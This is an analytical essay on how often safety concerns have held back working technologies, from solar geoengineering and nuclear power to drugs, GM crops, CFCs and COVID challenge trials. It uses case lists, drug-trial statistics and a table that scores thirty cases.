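Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-known proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spread fine particles about 20 kilometers up. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did something similar and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Whether solar geoengineering is feasible at full scale is untested. Nobody has built the fleet it would need or maintained such a layer of particles, and we can't tell from a single eruption what decades of spraying would do. The layer might thin the ozone or shift rainfall. If spraying suddenly stopped, the warming it had offset would return within years.

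AI Impacts estimates that solar geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. It attributes the lack of research to a scientific taboo. By its account, the technology was first proposed in 1974, and the taboo on publishing lasted about three decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Outdoor trials, however, still met fierce opposition.

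The British project SPICE planned in 2011 to hang a one-kilometer hose from a balloon over a disused airfield and pump about a bathtub of water up it. The engineers wanted to learn how a much longer hose might deliver particles to the stratosphere. The ETC Group, an environmental organization, published an open letter against the project that more than 50 groups eventually signed. The team cancelled the trial in the spring of 2012. The principal scientist said the reason was a patent application by engineers connected to the project, and Harrison thinks the application mattered more than the protest.

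Harvard's SCoPEx would have released up to two kilograms of a mineral such as chalk from a balloon 20 kilometers up, then steered the balloon back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and reacted with the air. An airliner emits about two kilograms of sulfur in twenty minutes. The team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing anything. That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups asked for the test to be canceled. Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold within weeks, and the university ended the project in 2024. Harrison estimates that the opposition raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points, compared with 10 to 30 for SPICE.

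Neither trial could have hurt anyone through its effect on the climate. The Saami letter mentioned "risks of catastrophic consequences" from the technology itself, which is a safety concern about its later use. It also cited moral hazard, the worry that governments would cut emissions less if they expected a cheap remedy. That is partly a fear of environmental harm, but a safer particle would increase the moral hazard. Other opponents said that no country or company had the right to control the world's climate, an objection that even a perfect trial would not answer.

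### Bans and private ventures since 2022

In 2022 the American startup Make Sunsets released sulfur from balloons in Mexico, less than ten grams per flight, to sell "cooling credits". The Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023. Tennessee outlawed solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Many supporters of the state laws feared harm from chemicals they wrongly believed aircraft were already spraying on the public. *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in August 2026, argues against state and federal bans on research.

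No treaty specifically bans solar geoengineering, but in 2010 the countries in the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to avoid any that might harm wildlife, except for small studies. Campaigners for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement want governments to rule it out. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) reports that researchers have concluded existing international law already points that way.

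Solar geoengineering is nevertheless attracting money. In May 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor trials. That October the company Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million. Researchers and funders met privately in Iceland to discuss the field, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage while regulation lags. But a researcher concludes in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) that a lone actor is unlikely to take control of the climate.

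Solar geoengineering counts as a technology held back by safety concerns only if it works at scale and some government would be using it if not for fear of the side effects. Neither has been established. AI Impacts itself is not surprised that nobody has deployed it, because the harm from warming is still fairly small and the method could work within months or years of a decision to use it. So far the restraint has been on research, with safety and moral objections delaying outdoor trials by more than a decade.

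Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that any decision will require better measuring tools, and that engineered particles could help build them. Small trials can show how particles clump, spread and react, but not how spraying would affect the monsoon, because that effect would be too faint to detect until people had sprayed enough, for long enough, to change the climate.

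## Counting the cases: how often it has happened

Much of the evidence on how often safety concerns hold back technology comes from collections of cases. These collections can't give a base rate, meaning the share of a defined group of technologies that were held back, because their compilers did not count the technologies that went ahead. One such collection, by AI Impacts, covers technologies that people passed up. AI Impacts has investigated only three of its cases, and nobody has shown that one of them, solar geoengineering, works at scale.

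Some fields have figures for this, such as medicine, where safety problems stopped about 9 percent of the new drugs that entered final trials between 1998 and 2008. Nobody has a comparable figure for technology in general. In 7 of 30 disputed cases, from nuclear aircraft to embryo editing, safety concerns were probably the main reason a working technology stayed out of use for at least ten years. Looser criteria raise the count to 22. Neither count gives a base rate, because these cases are well known for being disputed.

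### The existing lists

Besides geoengineering, AI Impacts has investigated nuclear power and challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It estimates that the lack of challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives. These estimates are rough, and the one for deaths is much higher than the "many thousands of lives" in another AI Impacts summary.

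Only nuclear power meets the definition of a feasible technology kept from deployment. Challenge trials do not meet it, because they are a research method and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. AI Impacts also names eleven plausible cases that it has not investigated, including airships, fracking, recreational drugs and dietary restrictions.

Maas has by far the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much more analysis. He did not limit it to safety concerns. His essay for Verfassungsblog describes ten groups of projects that governments abandoned. Six are weapons, such as Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The others include a Soviet forerunner of the internet and an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications.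 Apart from the weapons, nuclear aircraft are the only project whose abandonment Maas attributes even partly to risk.

Harrison found seven cases that resembled AI in who was promoting the technology and why people objected to it. Harrison considered only technologies that had drawn protests, so the list omits any that disappeared without them, as Bendectin did. It also includes fossil fuels, which still supply most of the world's energy. Nuclear power, geoengineering, chlorofluorocarbons and GM crops are on both Harrison's list and AI Impacts', so adding the lists would count them twice.

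### Are the lists too short or too long?

Maas argues that his list is too short because it can include only documented cases. People are also less likely to remember a proposal that nobody built than a weapon that a state built or a treaty that failed to stop it.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI systems, searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal". Many of the entries concerned systems already in use, since systems that developers drop at the planning stage rarely make the news. The researchers also surveyed people who work on AI, which can uncover projects that the public never heard about.

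The opposite objection is that many listed technologies failed for ordinary reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers' tastes. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay online, found this explanation far too weak. The energy that batteries store for their size or weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so the batteries of the 1900s were probably a much greater handicap than the car's image.

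Both objections have merit, but they affect different cases. Most forgotten projects probably ended before anyone ran a full-scale trial, so few of them would count as feasible technologies. The most likely exceptions are products that companies quietly withdrew to avoid lawsuits, like the plastics that suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Mistaken explanations matter more for the famous cases, because those are the ones people cite. Searching company records would add cases to the existing lists, while checking why each technology was held back would remove some. Nobody has done enough of either to know which effect is larger.

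### Medicines

Medicines are the best field for calculating a rate, because companies have to test a drug on people before they can sell it, and the trials leave records. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered pivotal trials, the large final trials that companies use to seek approval, between 1998 and 2008:

| Outcome | Drugs | Share of all 640 |
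|---|---|---|
| Approved in the United States | 230 | 35.9% |
| Approved only in other countries | 66 | 10.3% |
| Failed because it did not work well enough | 195 | 30.5% |
| Failed for commercial reasons | 74 | 11.6% |
| Failed because of safety | 59 | 9.2% |
| Failed for other reasons | 16 | 2.5% |

The study itself gives the safety figure as 17 percent, which is the share of the 344 failures. The share of all candidates is

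59 / 640 ≈ 9 percent

Some of the commercial failures may really have been safety failures, for example if a company expected lawsuits. Counting all of them as safety failures would raise the share only to 133 in 640, or 21 percent.

These shares still don't show how often safety concerns stopped a drug that worked, because some of the 59 would have failed anyway. Among drugs that either won approval or proved ineffective, 296 of 491 worked, or about 60 percent. If the same was true of the drugs stopped for safety, about 36 of them worked, and the share of working drugs that safety concerns stopped was

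36 / (296 + 36) ≈ 11 percent

This is a rough estimate because it leaves out the commercial failures and assumes dangerous drugs are as likely to work as safe ones. It also leaves out compounds that companies dropped earlier, often because they harmed animals.

Companies also abandon working drugs for commercial reasons. *Drug repurposing*, a review of why companies shelve drugs, mentions Thymitaq, an experimental cancer drug that was "clearly active" but not enough better than existing treatments to justify the investment. Of the articles in the review, 59 discussed lack of effectiveness as a reason for abandoning drugs, 35 business strategy and 28 safety. These reasons rank in the same order in the trial records, though the review counted articles rather than drugs.

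Safety concerns can also remove a medicine from sale after approval. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) identifies 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects, most often liver damage. That is about eight a year, but calculating the share of medicines withdrawn would require the number on sale. In 72 percent of cases the evidence consisted of anecdotal reports about individual patients. Such evidence is weak, but most of the withdrawals may still have been justified. A side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000 is nearly impossible to detect in a trial, so doctors' reports are often the first sign of it.

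A drug withdrawn in one country often remains available in others. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines drugs that some countries had taken off the market while others still listed them as essential.

The rate also varies widely by type of drug. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites an earlier review which found that most anti-obesity treatments had left the market over side effects. Semaglutide and similar injections have since become some of the best-selling medicines in the world, which a forecast based on those earlier drugs would have missed.

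None of these rates transfers easily to other technologies. A drug company has to show its product is safe before selling it, while most other products can be sold until someone shows they are dangerous, so safety concerns probably stop a smaller share of them. Drugs are an even weaker guide to something as large as nuclear power, because a drug is a single product and a patient can often take a different one.

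### A random sample of risks

Nobody has drawn a random sample of technologies and checked how many were held back. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) did something similar for risks to find out whether Europe or the United States regulated more cautiously. Earlier researchers had mostly generalized about whole countries from a few prominent subjects, such as GM food.

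Hammitt and colleagues collected 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, nearly 12,000 entries in all. They merged duplicates and dropped entries that no government could regulate, such as "friend does not appreciate a gift". From the remaining 2,878 risks they took 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers gave each risk a score of +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equal or impossible to compare. The scores varied as follows:

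| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complicated | 12 |

The average score over all the risks and years was close to zero, so neither Europe nor the United States was more cautious overall. Europe became slightly stricter after about 1990. When the researchers weighted the scores by their confidence in them, the average moved toward Europe by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five. The same change would result if three of the 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

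Europe's treatment of GM crops was therefore a poor guide to how it treated risks in general. The same could easily be true of the famous cases of restraint, which most writers on technology use.

The study's main limit is that it did not record whether any rule kept a product off the market. It compared the text of the rules, not how well governments enforced them, and it gave minor risks the same weight as major ones. The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the researchers found no rules. Most of the lists came from academic studies, and far more of the entries concerned the United States than Europe.

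Repeating the method for technologies would take a lot of work. Hammitt and colleagues spent two years building the list and scoring the sample, with a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants in the first year and two full-time graduate researchers in the second. The result would also be imprecise. If safety concerns had held back five technologies in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent.

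### False alarms

Critics of regulation often argue from false alarms, cases in which governments acted against a danger that did not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged examples and found 88. They accepted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had restricted something because of a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk was not there. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list with a verdict on each case:

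| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Bendectin |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Food irradiation |

Only one of the four false positives, food irradiation, held back a technology. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, which is closer to rushing a product into use. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it wrongly expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label. The list excludes Bendectin, a clear case of restraint, because lawsuits rather than regulators drove it off the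 market.

Four false alarms in 88 is about 5 percent, but this figure measures how often accusations of overreaction prove correct, not how often safety concerns hold back technology. If regulators had blocked thousands of products and been right every time, there would have been no false alarms. The figure also doesn't measure how often regulators are wrong, since nobody counted the restrictions that drew no accusations. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms "is misplaced", which goes further than their evidence allows.

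The list does weaken the critics' case. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports attacking overregulation, whose writers presumably picked strong examples. Yet 28 of the cases turned out to be real risks, including the ozone hole and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers had used questionable criteria that could make even nonexistent risks look real, treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proof of cause. He argued that this might explain why the researchers found so few false positives. The objection is plausible for some entries. For example, the list classes the flavoring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although regulators in the United States and Europe allow it in food. The objection is much weaker for acid rain, PCBs or mercury in fish,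 where the evidence of harm is strong.

The larger uncertainty is the 32 undecided cases. The share of false positives depends on how many of them prove to be false alarms, and on whether the 24 cases that fit neither answer, such as those in which no regulator acted, belong in the total:

| Undecided cases that prove false | False positives | Share of all 88 | Share of the 64 others |
|---|---|---|---|
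| None | 4 | 5% | 6% |
| A quarter | 12 | 14% | 19% |
| Half | 20 | 23% | 31% |
| All | 36 | 41% | 56% |

Setting aside Cox's objection, the bottom row is an upper limit because some of the undecided alarms led to little regulation. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, but few governments had restricted phones. GM crops, which Hansen and Tickner listed as undecided, are a better candidate for reclassification, given the US National Academies' later findings on health.

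### Thirty cases and four tests

The table below applies the tests for feasibility, cause, reach and duration to the cases from nuclear aircraft to solar geoengineering. Each row covers one technology in one country or group of countries, or worldwide.

On the strict reading, a case counts if the technology had done its job at full scale, safety concerns were probably the main reason it did not come into wide use, and the restraint covered at least one country for ten years or more. The loose reading includes all of these cases, plus any others in which the hardest part of the technology worked and safety concerns were a substantial reason for holding it back, for any length of time.

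| Case | Did it work? | Was safety the main reason? | Reach | Duration | Reading it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Austria | Yes, elsewhere | Probably | One country | 1978 to now | Strict |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Yes | Very likely | One country | 1987 to now | Strict |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Yes | Yes | One country | 2011 to now | Strict |
| Bendectin | Yes | Yes | United States | 1983–2013 | Strict |
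| GM crops, EU | Yes | Mostly | 25 of 27 members | 1998 to now | Strict |
| GM wheat | Yes, in field trials | Probably | Worldwide until about 2020 | 2004 to now in most countries | Strict |
| Insect-resistant eggplant, India | Yes, in Bangladesh | Yes | One country | 2010 to now | Strict |
| Supersonic flights over US land | Yes | Only for a limited service | United States | 1973 to now | Loose |
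| New nuclear reactors, US | Yes | Unclear | Further growth only | 1970s to now | Loose |
| Nuclear power, Philippines | Yes, elsewhere | Unclear | One country | 1986 to now | Loose |
| Nuclear ship *Mutsu* | Yes, in trials | For the delay only | Japan | 1974–1991 | Loose |
| Nuclear gas production | Partly | Partly | United States | 1974 to now | Loose |
| Nuclear excavation | Partly | Partly | United States | 1970s to now | Loose |
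| Whooping cough vaccine | Yes | Yes | United States | Months | Loose |
| Cessna's piston planes | Yes | For one company | United States | 1986–1996 | Loose |
| Lyme vaccine | Yes | Unclear | Worldwide | 2002 to now | Loose |
| Implant materials | Yes | Yes | United States | Early 1990s to 1998 | Loose |
| Golden Rice and GM eggplant, Philippines | Eggplant yes, rice partly | Yes | One country | 2024 to now | Loose |
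| Gene-edited plants, EU | Yes | Mostly | 27 countries | 2018 to now | Loose |
| Irradiated meat | Yes | Partly | United States | Decades, to now | Loose |
| Recombinant DNA | In the laboratory | Yes | Research worldwide | 1974 to about 1980 | Loose |
| Mitochondrial donation | Yes | Partly | United States | 2015 to now | Loose |
| Nuclear aircraft | No | No | | | Neither |
| Nuclear cargo ships, US and West Germany | Yes | No, cost | | | Neither |
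| Supersonic airliners worldwide | Yes | No, cost | | | Neither |
| Sterile seeds | No | No, farmers' income | | | Neither |
| In vitro fertilization | Not until 1978 | No | | | Neither |
| Human cloning | No | Probably not | | | Neither |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Partly | | | Neither |
| Solar geoengineering | Untested at scale | Unclear | | | Neither |

Seven of the 30 cases pass the strict reading and 22 pass the loose one. Of the 23 that fail the strict reading, eight fail because nobody had shown that the technology worked, ten because safety was not clearly the main reason, and five because the restraint has lasted less than ten years. The two counts therefore differ mostly because the strict reading requires safety to be the main reason. Under that requirement, restraint is uncommon even among famous disputes, but it occurred in most of them if safety can be one reason among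 several.

Some of these cases could reasonably be classified differently. GM crops in Europe are the most debatable strict case, because the national bans since 2015 need not be based on safety. GM wheat is also uncertain, because its market was shrinking when Monsanto abandoned it. Moving both to the loose group would leave five strict cases. Heritable gene editing doesn't qualify even for the loose group because nobody can yet do it reliably, but someone who accepts the three births in China as proof of feasibility would include it there.

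The unit of counting changes the result even more. Nuclear power fills five rows of the table and GM crops four. If each technology counted once, the table would have 21 rows, of which three (nuclear power, GM crops and Bendectin) would pass the strict reading and 15 the loose one. If each of the 25 EU members without GM crops had its own row, 31 of 54 cases would pass the strict reading. The strict share is 23 percent with the current rows, but it would be 14 percent if each technology counted once and 57 percent if those EU members were counted separately.

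The table also leaves out many clearly harmful products. Chlorofluorocarbons and PCBs, toxic oils once used in electrical equipment, worked well, but governments banned them, and both would pass the strict reading. Writers on restraint usually look for technologies that people might regret losing, so they pass over most products of this kind. Including them would quickly raise the strict total. The table also omits technologies that spread even though they frightened people, such as mobile phones and fluoridated water. Without a complete list of both kinds, nobody can say whether the true share is higher or lower than the table's.

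None of the strict cases in the table permanently kept a working technology out of every country. GM wheat came closest, with no commercial planting anywhere for about 16 years after Monsanto dropped it. The Lyme vaccine has been unavailable worldwide for longer, but weak demand may explain that. Chlorofluorocarbons are a better example of nearly worldwide restraint, but countries restricted them only after decades of use.

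### Restraints still in force in December 2026

Of the 22 cases that pass the loose reading, the restraint is still in force in 16, including six of the seven that also pass the strict reading. The 16 include the Philippine court ruling, which was still in force at the last report, in December 2025, and American reactors, although no national law forbids them.

The six holds that ended lasted from a few months, for the whooping cough vaccine, to 30 years, for Bendectin. The 16 still in force have lasted a median of about 30 years.

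Pending decisions could end six of the 16 cases: supersonic flight over American land, a Lyme vaccine, gene-edited plants in the EU, Golden Rice and eggplant in the Philippines, and nuclear power in Italy and the Philippines. If all six ended, ten would remain, including Austria's 48-year-old ban on nuclear power.

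## Explaining why restraint held or failed

Six of the 22 restraints that pass the loose reading have ended. Fear of lawsuits was behind five of the 22, and four of those have ended, so the Lyme vaccine is the only such product still missing. The other 17 resulted mostly from votes, government decisions and public distrust, and only two of them have ended. The Japanese ship *Mutsu* completed its trials, and the rules on recombinant DNA loosened. A company that fears lawsuits may return if the law changes, but voters' and shoppers' minds are much harder to change.

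Writers on restraint have also suggested more specific causes. Each has cases that fit it and cases that don't.

### Substitutes and the phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn and are barely toxic, so companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

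A good substitute makes a technology easy to give up, so few people will fight a ban. But a substitute does not guarantee restraint. Other spray-can propellants cost less than CFCs, and almost every American company had switched before the government banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Most European countries went on using CFC sprays, although European companies already made CFC-free versions for the American market.

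CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had identified several replacements by the late 1970s but found them too toxic or too expensive. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs were legal.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the next year DuPont, which made CFCs, came out in favor of international limits on them. It had commercial reasons as well as scientific ones. The loss of the American spray market had left the industry with too many CFC factories, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. Refrigerator buyers would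 hardly notice the increase, since the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's price. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between companies and environmentalists coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC production by about half over the following decade. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out. Production and use fell by more than 80 percent within ten years.

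People often explain this success by saying that substitutes were ready before the treaty. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont identified the main replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested the claim by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. The counts were low and flat until 1987. Patents then rose by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent, compared with similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135 and 180 percent.

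Patents climbed gradually over several years after the signing, which suggests companies had not been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable. If they had, patents should have jumped soon after the signing. Dugoua reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2025. So chemists knew the molecules before 1987, but companies had not yet learned to make and use them in thousands of products. However, scientists firmly linked CFCs to the ozone hole within months of the signing, so some of the increase in patents may reflect the science rather than the treaty.

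The substitutes didn't work out quite as DuPont had planned. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and only about 15 percent of former CFC uses went to similar fluorine-based chemicals. Among these, HCFCs damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and HFCs are strong greenhouse gases that countries agreed in 2016 to cut back. DuPont says it still uses CFCs to make one product, as the treaty allows where no suitable substitute exists.

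Restraint on CFCs could become nearly worldwide and permanent probably mainly because substitutes were available or looked likely. The availability of substitutes is much less useful for predicting which countries will act first.

### When engineers remove the hazard

A technical fix makes a technology safer, so people who objected only to the danger no longer have a reason to object. Recombinant DNA is the best example, since most of the research resumed once scientists had safer ways to do it. Britain likewise legalized mitochondrial donation after three favorable safety reviews.

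Technical fixes don't always end restraint. Sterile seed would have limited the spread of modified genes, one of the main worries about GM crops, yet it provoked more opposition than the crops themselves. Safer reactor designs haven't ended Austria's ban on nuclear power. If experts make the decision and the objection really is about the hazard, a technical fix is strong evidence that restraint will end, but in other cases it is weak evidence.

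### Challenge trials and lopsided blame

Regulators are easier to blame for approving something that kills people than for refusing something that would have saved lives, because the people who die without it rarely know it would have saved them. Rick Korzekwa, who drew lessons from Heninger's three case studies for AI Impacts, thinks this helps explain how regulators can block technologies worth billions of dollars, and gives human challenge trials as an example.

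In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate half of a large group and wait for people to catch the disease. In a challenge trial they infect everyone on purpose, so they need far fewer people and less time. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith) proposed such trials for COVID-19, using healthy volunteers, perhaps aged 20 to 45, who already lived where the virus was spreading. Researchers would first have to find a dose that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would.

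Challenge trials are less rare than AI Impacts' count of at least 60 between 1970 and 2018 suggests. *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* found 308 studies with 15,046 infected participants between 1980 and 2021. In the studies that reported serious harm, 0.2 percent of participants suffered it because of the infection. COVID-19 was newer and had no reliable treatment, but by the time British researchers submitted their plan, they put the risk of death for a young, healthy volunteer at 1 in 250,000, according to Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. For the 36 people they eventually recruited, the chance that anyone would die was therefore about

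36 / 250,000 ≈ 1 in 7,000

Nobody could measure the risk of lasting illness nearly as well.

Rosenheck found that three organizations prepared for Covid-19 challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected. The drug company Johnson & Johnson paid for a supply of the virus because it feared the pandemic would fade before it could test its vaccine, as had happened with its Ebola vaccine in 2015. The NIH also ordered a supply, but Anthony Fauci, who led its work on infectious diseases, called the trials a "Plan C or D". A death would have damaged trust in the NIH and perhaps in vaccines generally, while the benefit of a faster vaccine would have gone to the whole world. Only Britain went ahead. A government task force commissioned the study, a special ethics committee approved it, and the first volunteers received the virus in March 2021.

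Lopsided blame fits the NIH's reluctance to run a challenge trial, but another good explanation is that the trial would probably have come too late to speed up the first vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna began their large ordinary trials on July 27, 2020, and had results in November because the virus was spreading so fast. The British researchers needed about a year to prepare their challenge trial. At that pace, an American program that started in March 2020 would have infected its first volunteers after regulators had authorized the first vaccines. A more urgent effort might have been faster, and a challenge trial would have been very useful if those vaccines had failed. But fear of blame probably didn't delay the first vaccines by much, and AI Impacts' estimate of the lives lost looks too high.

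Lopsided blame also explains less in the other cases than one might expect. In the seven cases that pass the strict reading, voters, politicians or companies stopped the technology, and no specialist safety agency refused it. The FDA left Bendectin on the market, and India's regulator had cleared the insect-resistant eggplant before a minister stopped it. Excessive caution by regulators is a more plausible explanation where the result was higher costs and delay, as it may have been with American reactors.

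### Thin benefits and concentrated risk

A related explanation is that restraint depends on who gains and who loses money. When a technology's benefits are spread thinly, nobody gains enough to fight for it, while the one company or agency that would take the blame has a strong reason to stop. The suppliers who stopped selling materials for implants fit this pattern. In the phase-out of CFCs, by contrast, a handful of producers expected to gain from the restraint itself, and its costs fell lightly on many buyers.

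Small benefits help explain why companies drop a product without a fight, but large profits don't guarantee that they will win one. Harrison reports that the 2010 extension of German nuclear reactors' lives was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners, who lost the extension within months. American biotech companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, yet Europe still grows almost no GM crops.

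### Chokepoints and professional norms

A chokepoint makes restraint easier, because a few people can stop everyone by withholding a permit or a material. One example is the budget rider that keeps mitochondrial donation and embryo editing out of American clinics. But chokepoints seldom extend across a border, as John Zhang's trip to Mexico showed. The people who control a chokepoint can also choose not to use it, as Britain's ethics committee did when it approved the COVID-19 study. Chokepoints are the most reliable way to keep a restraint in force within one country, but they don't explain why anyone wants it.

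Professional norms work by threatening a person's career. Korzekwa thinks scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small and politicians defer to them. He also thinks norms are strongest when they back up enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA would face a fine and might also lose its standing with doctors entirely.

Norms can hold back research for decades while it depends on universities and public grants, as with the long taboo on solar geoengineering research, but they are weak once private investors are interested. They also have little power over outsiders. Harrison reports that an independent researcher in Britain secretly released particles in 2021 and 2022, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. IVF is a clearer failure of restraint, since Edwards and Steptoe found private money.

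### Accidents

A vivid accident can make an abstract danger easy to picture. Italy's votes against nuclear power and Germany's final decision to phase it out came soon after nuclear accidents. The discovery of the ozone hole had a similar effect.

Accidents explain when a country restrains a technology much better than whether it does. Some countries restricted GM crops without any accident, and Austria rejected nuclear power before Three Mile Island. France kept building reactors after Chernobyl. Italy and Germany already had large anti-nuclear movements, which could use the news of Chernobyl. Korzekwa suggests that opponents may cite famous disasters because they are persuasive, whatever first turned people against the technology.

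### Harrison's estimates of protest

Harrison estimated how much protest contributed in several cases, including some weapons and climate policies that fall outside the definition of restraint used here. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which protest raised the chance of the outcome:

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's stricter climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
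| Cancellation of the SCoPEx solar trial | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE solar trial | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |
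| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison spent two to four hours reading about each case before making a judgment, so the ranges are informed guesses. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig pointed out that the original method wrongly treated the outcome as certain with protest, because it subtracted the chance of the outcome without protest from 100 percent. If a ban had a 20 percent chance without protest and a 50 percent chance with it, protest added 30 percentage points, but the original method would have given 80. Harrison then redefined the figures as the difference between the two chances.

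Only the range for British climate policy is centered above 50 points, so even by Harrison's figures protest was usually one cause among several. The estimates can't show how often protest works, because Harrison looked for cases where it might have mattered. Harrison also discloses having taken part in protests against AI.

The differences between cases are more informative than the numbers. Both canceled solar trials were university projects, and Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily. Harrison also found that campaigners against GM crops talked more about injustice than about risk, which is another reason to doubt that safety concerns alone explain Europe's moratorium.

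### Rivals abroad

A country that holds back alone may lose business to countries that don't, which gives its companies a reason to demand an end to the restraint. After the American ban on CFC sprays, European producers kept their market, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American companies lost 20 percent of world sales. England tried to keep its early industrial machinery to itself by banning exports and the emigration of skilled workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites this as a failure and finds no compelling evidence that governments could have suppressed earlier technologies that transformed production. England's motive was profit rather than safety, but the case shows how hard it is to stop others from copying something so valuable.

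Yet competition from rivals rarely ended the restraints considered here. Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building theirs. Europe continued to resist GM crops as they spread elsewhere. American companies lost sales to European competitors but did not get CFC sprays allowed again at home, and the losses gave DuPont a reason to want rules that also bound its competitors. The Montreal Protocol limited competition from countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

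Rivalry is a strong explanation for why restraint is so rarely worldwide, but a weak one for why it ends in a particular country.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Thirty cases are too few to separate eight causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are

2⁸ = 256

possible combinations, and most of them never occur in the table. The cases also overlap, since they cover only 21 technologies and a single accident can affect nuclear power in several countries at once.

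A list of only the technologies that people held back can show that accidents often came before restraint, but not that accidents usually lead to it. Showing that would also require looking at accidents that changed little. For example, the collapse of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people, yet China went on to build more hydropower than any other country.
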